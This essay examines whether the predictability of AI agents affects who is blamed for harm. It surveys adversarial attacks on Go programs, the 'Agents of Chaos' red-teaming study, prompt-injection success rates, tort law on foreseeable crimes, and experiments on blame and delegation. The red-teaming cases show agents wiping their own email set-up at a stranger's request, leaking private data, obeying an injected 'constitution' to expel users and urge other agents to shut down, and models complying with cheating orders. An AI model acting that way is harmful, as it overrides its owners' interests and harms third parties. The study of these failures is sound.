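The best-known demonstration of a repeatable weakness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and doesn't defend it until it is too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

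KataGo's average performance was superb, but it didn't show how the program would do against an opponent who had studied it. Anyone who had watched it play a million normal games would have predicted an easy win, while those who knew the trick could predict with similar confidence that it would lose.

Defences only partly worked. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the vulnerable positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. These results are now old and concern programs that only play Go, so we can't infer from them how often a current AI agent will fail.

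Predictability helps an attacker only if there is a weakness to find. A good lock is highly predictable, but a burglar who owns an identical one still needs the key. Repeatability also helps the defender, who can replay an attack, fix the weakness and check that the fix works.

Making an agent more erratic would be a poor defence in any case. If an attack works at random one time in 500, an attacker who can try it 1,000 times undetected has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a repeatable agent, an attack that fails once will fail every time unless the attacker changes something.

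### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, describes a study in which twenty AI researchers tried over two weeks to make six AI agents fail, mostly through ordinary conversation. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a chat server. It could run any command on its computer and edit its own instructions. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The paper reports eleven case studies, nearly all of which involve failures, and five more in which the agents withstood the attack.

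In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for deleting a single message. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when the agent asked her to, and it wiped its own email set-up. The owner, who wrote "You broke my toy", had not agreed to any of this.

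The reset didn't protect the secret, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The paper's later remark that the agent deleted the owner's "entire mail server" overstates the damage, since the owner was able to reinstall the software by hand. Asking for confirmation before a drastic act is a common safeguard, but it protects the owner only if the request reaches someone entitled to answer it. Here the agent asked the stranger for confirmation instead of the owner.

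Another agent sent a non-owner a list of 124 emails. A different one refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but disclosed it when asked for the email's full text. A researcher also tried to impersonate an agent's owner by changing his display name to the owner's. The agent wasn't fooled in a channel where it had already seen his account number, but it was fooled in a new private chat, where it wiped its stored memory and settings at his request.

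In the clearest case of prompt injection, a researcher persuaded an agent to treat a shared document of rules as its "constitution" and then edited the rules. The agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked.

The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to follow more than a dozen variations on fake system commands, as well as instructions hidden in an image. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, however harmless the researcher made the request sound. The study was designed to show that such weaknesses exist, not to measure how common they are, so its eleven cases don't imply a failure rate. They do show that to predict her agent in use, an owner would need to know what twenty people were going to say to it, some of whom were trying to think of something she hadn't.

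### How often prompt injection works now

Developers now publish estimates of how often such attacks succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the model withstood in the company's own tests rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

Attackers usually get more than one try, so a security company called Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI published such estimates for GPT-6 Astra, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026:

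| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |

The two companies used different sets of attacks, so the table shows that each has improved but not which is safer. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat had reported a success rate of 31.5 per cent against the browser agent running on Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

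Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

How a deployer sets up an agent can matter more than which model it chooses. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent over 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, eight would have been enough to reach that figure. So the agent must have been easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, and an attacker can look for the easy ones.

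A low rate of successful attacks in a test may also mean only that the testers didn't think of the right attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample.

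In ordinary statistics, 720 independent trials without a failure would make us 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.4 per cent. That calculation assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker has good reason to try something different. Willison (2026) makes this point about an agent that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although PromptArmor is an AI security company and has an interest in finding them.

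### Attacker, deployer, developer and user

A successful attack leaves no gap in culpability if the attacker knew what he was doing. The receptionist who renamed the folder used the agent much as Saunders used his unwitting wife, and the agent's predictability makes her more clearly to blame, because she could be sure of the result. Many attackers will be anonymous, abroad or penniless, but as with the dropped chewing gum, there is a culprit even if nobody can find him. The victim may still get no money, which is reason enough for her to want to know who else is responsible.

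The deployer decides what the agent may read and do. If a storage company lets an agent read any document a client uploads and also permanently delete files, anyone who writes such a document may be able to make the agent delete files. The company could separate the two permissions or keep deleted folders for 30 days. The developer can't choose these arrangements for each customer, but it trains the model to resist attacks and knows the most about how they succeed. It is at fault if it skimps on that training or advertises an attack success rate of zero without explaining what the test covered.

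The user, here the storage company's technician, is less responsible because he can't see instructions hidden in a client's document and didn't choose the agent's permissions. He would share the blame if he had switched off or ignored a warning.

*Agents of Chaos* considers blaming the lost email set-up on the person who made the request, the owner who hadn't set access controls, the makers of the agent software, and the model's provider. Who is to blame depends largely on whether the request was malicious. The researcher who made it had been invited to try to break the agents, so she did nothing wrong. If a hostile stranger had done the same, the stranger would be to blame, and the owner would have to explain why anyone who could message the agent could get it to reset his account. The owner would have a fair complaint against the software's makers if they had made unrestricted access the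 default without a clear warning.

### Crimes that somebody should have expected

Many people feel that only the criminal should answer for the harm a crime causes. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, attributes this view to the "man in the street", who would blame the mugger and not a more remote defendant who was "merely" negligent. Robertson describes two legal arguments that reflect it. The first is that people generally have no duty to protect others from harm. The storage company can hardly use this argument, because it agreed to look after the clinic's files. The second is that the crime is an intervening cause, which breaks the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm.

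Courts used to accept the second argument almost automatically, but they now usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a careless defendant escapes liability by proving that it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit "this type of act". The instruction's notes quote a related rule from the second *Restatement* of American tort law. If the defendant's conduct is careless because someone is likely to act in a certain way, that person's act doesn't excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. For example, a watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability just because a thief emptied it.

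The Colorado Supreme Court applied this approach in *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (2023). A drunken passenger in Denver began punching his taxi driver, and a passer-by, Jose Garcia, tried to help the driver. The passenger beat Garcia, stole the taxi and ran him over with it. The company had not fitted the taxi with a partition or interior cameras. A lower court held that the company should have foreseen the punches but not the use of the taxi as a weapon.

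The Supreme Court disagreed and restored the jury's verdict of $1,605,000, which put 45 per cent of the fault on the company and 55 per cent on the attacker. It held that, to be liable, the company didn't have to foresee exactly how the injuries would happen, as long as the harm was within the foreseeable risk. The company's own safety manual had warned drivers about irate and even homicidal passengers. The court held only that a reasonable jury could decide this way, not that every jury would have to.

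This reasoning applies readily to a known type of attack in a new form. Suppose a fraudster sends the clinic a document that contains hidden instructions. The clinic stores it, and the maintenance agent reads it during a clean-up and permanently deletes the patient records. The instructions are new, and they get past a filter that catches all the familiar ones. The storage company could truthfully say that it could not have predicted them. But hidden instructions are a well-known danger to agents that read documents. The system cards that developers publish are evidence of this, as the safety manual was in the taxi case. A jury could reasonably find that the new wording matters no more than the attacker's choice of weapon did in Denver.

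The clinic would still have to show that the company had been careless. The company might have taken all reasonable care if it had kept deleted folders for 30 days and the fraudster had found a previously unknown way to erase them permanently. The company would also have a better case if the whole type of attack were new, as prompt injection once was.

Some courts are stricter with victims. Under one Californian decision, a crime breaks the connection unless it was "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of people. The storage company's lawyers would argue that a general warning about prompt injection isn't particular enough. The clinic could reply that the hazard was particular, because the company's agent read clients' documents and could destroy their files.

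British courts are also cautious about holding people liable for other people's crimes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, partly because it hadn't known vandals were getting in. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), however, it held that the government could be liable for the carelessness of officers who let young offenders escape and damage a yacht, because the officers were in charge of them. A company that runs an agent, holds its clients' files and has read about earlier attacks looks more like the officers than the cinema's owner.

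Developers may find the defence hard to use too. *Collins v. Navistar* (2013) concerned a lorry driver who died after someone threw a lump of concrete at his windscreen. A Californian appeal court held that the defence didn't suit a claim that the windscreen was badly designed, partly because the thrower hadn't been taking advantage of the design. An agent's developer could argue that a prompt injection does take advantage of the design. But developers should build models to resist such attacks because they are likely, so the rule about the unlocked warehouse would count against the developer.

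### Predicting the attacker as well

Someone who believes prediction would close the responsibility gap can reply that none of these agents was perfectly predictable, because their deployers couldn't foresee what an attacker would send them. If the storage company had known that the receptionist would rename the folder that afternoon and still let the job run, it would have had no more excuse than the operations manager.

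The reply is correct, but it requires the company to know a great deal. Anyone with an email address can send text to an agent that reads email, so the company would need to foresee what all of these people would do. It would also need to know what each of them had learned about the agent, including weaknesses that its developer hadn't discovered. Most of this knowledge is about people, so making the agent more predictable wouldn't provide it.

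Attackers can also react to a forecast. If the company predicts an attack by email and blocks it, an attacker who finds out may use a shared file instead, which would make the prediction false. A forecast of an attacker's behaviour can be reliable only if he doesn't learn of it or has no better option when he does.

The company may therefore do better to make its own checks unpredictable. Suppose it can check either all incoming emails or all shared files on any one night, and a check always catches an attack. An attack by email would cost it $300,000, and an attack through a file would cost $100,000. If it always checks the emails, an attacker who knows this will use a file and cost it $100,000. If it chooses at random, checking the emails three nights in four, the expected loss is $75,000 either way:

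- by email: 1/4 × $300,000 = $75,000
- by file: 3/4 × $100,000 = $75,000

The attacker gains nothing from knowing these odds, and the company doesn't have to predict which method he will use.

A deployer can also look for limits that hold whatever an attacker writes. Keeping deleted folders for 30 days would have saved the clinic's records from the receptionist, if someone had noticed the loss within that time. Such a limit is harder to find for an agent that pays invoices, because it must be able to pay people its owner has never met. The company can cap each payment and each day's total, but a convincing enough false invoice will still get through, and the bank may not be able to recover the money.

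## How people assign blame when they delegate

A manager at the storage company who wants more disk space could tell the maintenance agent which folders to delete, or tell it to free as much space as possible and let it choose. The second instruction makes it harder for her to predict what the agent will do, which may help her avoid blame if a client later complains. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on whether people delegate for this reason, and whether others blame them less when they do.

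### Passing on an unfair decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Player A decides how to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. He can give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. In the main version, which 144 students played, A can also hand the decision to B, who can't refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, may then give up a point to take up to 7 from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher use these deductions to measure whom the receivers hold responsible.

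In another version, with 132 other students, A could hand the decision to a computerised die instead. Everyone knew that the die would choose the unfair division 40 per cent of the time. The receivers made these average deductions after an unfair division:

| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A himself (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
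| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

By delegating to B, A avoided about 70 per cent of the punishment, and B took most of it instead. Delegating to the die protected A much less. The odds don't explain the difference, because 40 per cent of the Bs who received the decision also chose the unfair division. A more likely explanation is that receivers could blame B but not the die, and an AI agent is more like the die in this respect.

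Danaher's retribution gap depends on people still wanting to punish someone when a machine causes harm, but the receivers in the die version seem to have wanted less punishment. They took about 5 points in total from A and B when the unfair outcome came from A himself, but 3.7 when it came from the die.

An A could also expect more points from delegating to B (0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93) than from making the unfair choice himself (4.73) or being fair (4.80). When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of As delegated, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. When 96 other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers did not become harsher towards those who delegated.

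### Whether a predictable delegate shifts less blame

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that implies how people would assign blame if everybody knew what B would do, though they did not test this case. Under this measure, each person is responsible in proportion to how much their move raised the probability of the bad outcome, and chance moves don't count.

Suppose observers expect a fifth of As to choose the unfair division themselves and half to delegate, and expect half of Bs to be unfair. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair division is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. If A delegates, it rises to 0.5, and if B then chooses the unfair division, it rises to 1. A's delegation accounts for 0.05 of the total rise of 0.55, so A has about 9 per cent of the responsibility and B has the rest. If everyone knows that B is always unfair, the probability starts at 0.7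 and rises to 1 as soon as A delegates, so A has all of the responsibility.

This measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, more than measures based on people's intentions (29 per cent) or on the outcome (21 per cent). But it has not been shown to work for a fully predictable delegate, and an experiment by Lucas Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher summarise, suggests it might not. A player could either keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. The recipient was certain to get nothing either way, but observers punished the player less when he went through the intermediary. People may therefore be lenient towards someone who acts through another person even when the result is entirely predictable.

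### Getting a machine to cheat without saying so

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

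- **Explicit rules:** they specified which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the program on. One set was honest, one cheated occasionally, and one always reported a six.
- **A vague goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, let those in the last three groups decide whether to delegate at all. The results for those who did were very similar to the first study's:

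| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| Through chosen examples | 50% |
| Through a vague goal | 15% |

The last figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat seriously. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

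Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a one can hardly deny that she is cheating. If she turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that the program chose how to earn it. This explanation is plausible, but when the researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt, they found no clear pattern.

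The vague methods let people avoid stating what they wanted, but people could still largely predict what they would get, so the excuse did not depend on real ignorance. A participant who set the dial to maximum profit had little reason to be surprised when the program reported only sixes. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct. Even with explicit rules, which made the program completely predictable, people cheated more than when they reported in person, a result the researchers had not expected.

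In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for a person and those for an AI model. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. People complied only about 40 per cent of the time, even though they earned more by complying. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But someone who gives dishonest orders to a machine that reliably follows them can foresee the result better than someone who gives them to a human employee with a conscience.

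### Do delegators prefer not to know?

Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people a method of instruction, so the participants did not choose to be vague. In the second study, about half delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had expected more to delegate when the method was vague. People didn't seem to seek out deniability, though they used it when they had it.

Some delegators wanted to know how their agent would behave. In another experiment, participants saw the past reports of human and machine agents before choosing one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The past reports made the agents more predictable, and participants used them to find one that would cheat.

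Experiments without delegation provide stronger evidence of chosen ignorance. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters gave up the extra dollar. In a second version, the other person's payments were hidden. Participants could reveal them for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent didn't. Some may not have been curious, but others probably preferred to take the $6 without knowing whether it hurt the other person.

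A company can do something similar by not testing its agent. Rane's worry that developers avoid tests so they can plead ignorance is therefore psychologically realistic, but laboratory experiments with a dollar at stake are poor evidence of how often companies do this.

### Blame for users, developers and machines

Whether ignorance is worth choosing depends partly on how other people respond to it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Between 52 and 56 people read each version of the story and rated blame from 0 to 100:

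| What happened | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI | How well Henry could foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | 81 |
| Henry asks it to make money quickly, and it decides to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | 42 |
| Henry only says he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 41 |

Ratings of Henry's blame and foresight fall together, as we would expect if unpredictability excuses people. But Henry orders a crime only in the first version, and that alone could explain why blame falls between the first and second. The ratings hardly change between the second and third versions, even though the AI becomes more autonomous and Henry asks for less.

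A further study also asked people to judge the AI's developer. One group of 81 people read that Henry had ordered the hack, and that the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Another group of 78 people read that Henry had only asked for money, and that the developer had skipped tests which, according to experts, could have revealed the problem. The second group thought the developer was less able to foresee the harm, rating its foresight at 62, compared with 81 in the first group. But the second group rated its blame at 82, compared with 78 in the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

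So participants blamed a developer that had avoided finding out at least as much as one that knew. But the second story had no criminal user to share the blame, which may have raised the developer's rating. A better experiment would keep Henry's request the same and change only what the developer had tested. Still, the participants' reaction fits an argument in *Mele's Digital Zygote* that, if there were accepted standards for training and evaluating AI systems, a developer that fell short of them would be to blame whether or not it could have foreseen the harm.

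In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults one of three stories about a legal decision that went wrong. As the AI's role grew from organising documents to doing most of the analysis, participants' ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene in the stories where the AI did more. Participants might have been responding to his loss of control, so the result doesn't show that people excuse a reviewer because the AI is unpredictable.

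Blaming the AI can also have consequences for the victim of an accident. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving AI, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Among those who passed an attention check, 36 per cent put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The jurors then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault and had to divide the fault again. In 73 per cent of the verdicts in which they had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it.

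Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party's share raises the others in proportion. But even after allowing for that, the user or victim received extra fault in 27 per cent of the verdicts. One juror first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the deployer's AI. When the juror could no longer assign fault to the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, but the deployer's fell to 30.

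### Why these results don't show who deserves blame

Evidence about how people assign blame helps predict what juries, customers and managers will do, but it doesn't show whether their judgments are right. *Rethinking personhood and agency* distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute to them, and warns that users may be too quick to pass responsibility to a machine.

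The experiments give reasons for caution. An A who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points on average if the division was unfair but only 0.56 if it was fair, although he had made the same choice with the same knowledge. Carro and Lagnado also retold the story in which Henry asks for money, describing the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Henry's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although what he deserved can't have changed, since he had done exactly the same thing.

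These results might carry more weight for someone who holds the second kind of theory Oimann and Tollon describe, in which a person is responsible because resentment toward them is fitting. Even then, a survey could not settle the matter, because a response can be common without being fitting.

### Unpredictability as a choice

Deployers partly decide how much they know about what an agent will do. They can give a vague instruction, skip a test, or buy an agent without asking how it fails. Attributing accountability problems entirely to unpredictability overlooks these choices, because it treats unpredictability as a fact about the agent that the deployer has to accept. If ignorance reliably protects deployers from blame, they have a reason to stay ignorant, so the way we assign blame may itself make harms less predictable.

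More predictable agents would not remove this incentive. Suppose the maintenance agent has a button that shows exactly which folders it will delete that night. The manager, who wants disk space, never presses it, and the agent deletes the clinic's records. She didn't know this would happen, but she could have found out, so her ignorance was a choice rather than bad luck. Her position is much like John's would be if he threw away the booklet that explained his button.

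The manager may choose an unpredictable agent for reasons other than avoiding blame. An agent that learns may make fewer mistakes than one with a fixed rule, which benefits her clients. She may also have a good reason not to press the button if checking the list would take four hours every night and the agent can't delete anything permanently. If her choice saves time or gets better results, she can defend it by weighing those benefits against the risk to her clients. But if the list takes a minute to read and she avoids it only so that she can later say she never saw it, her ignorance should not excuse her.
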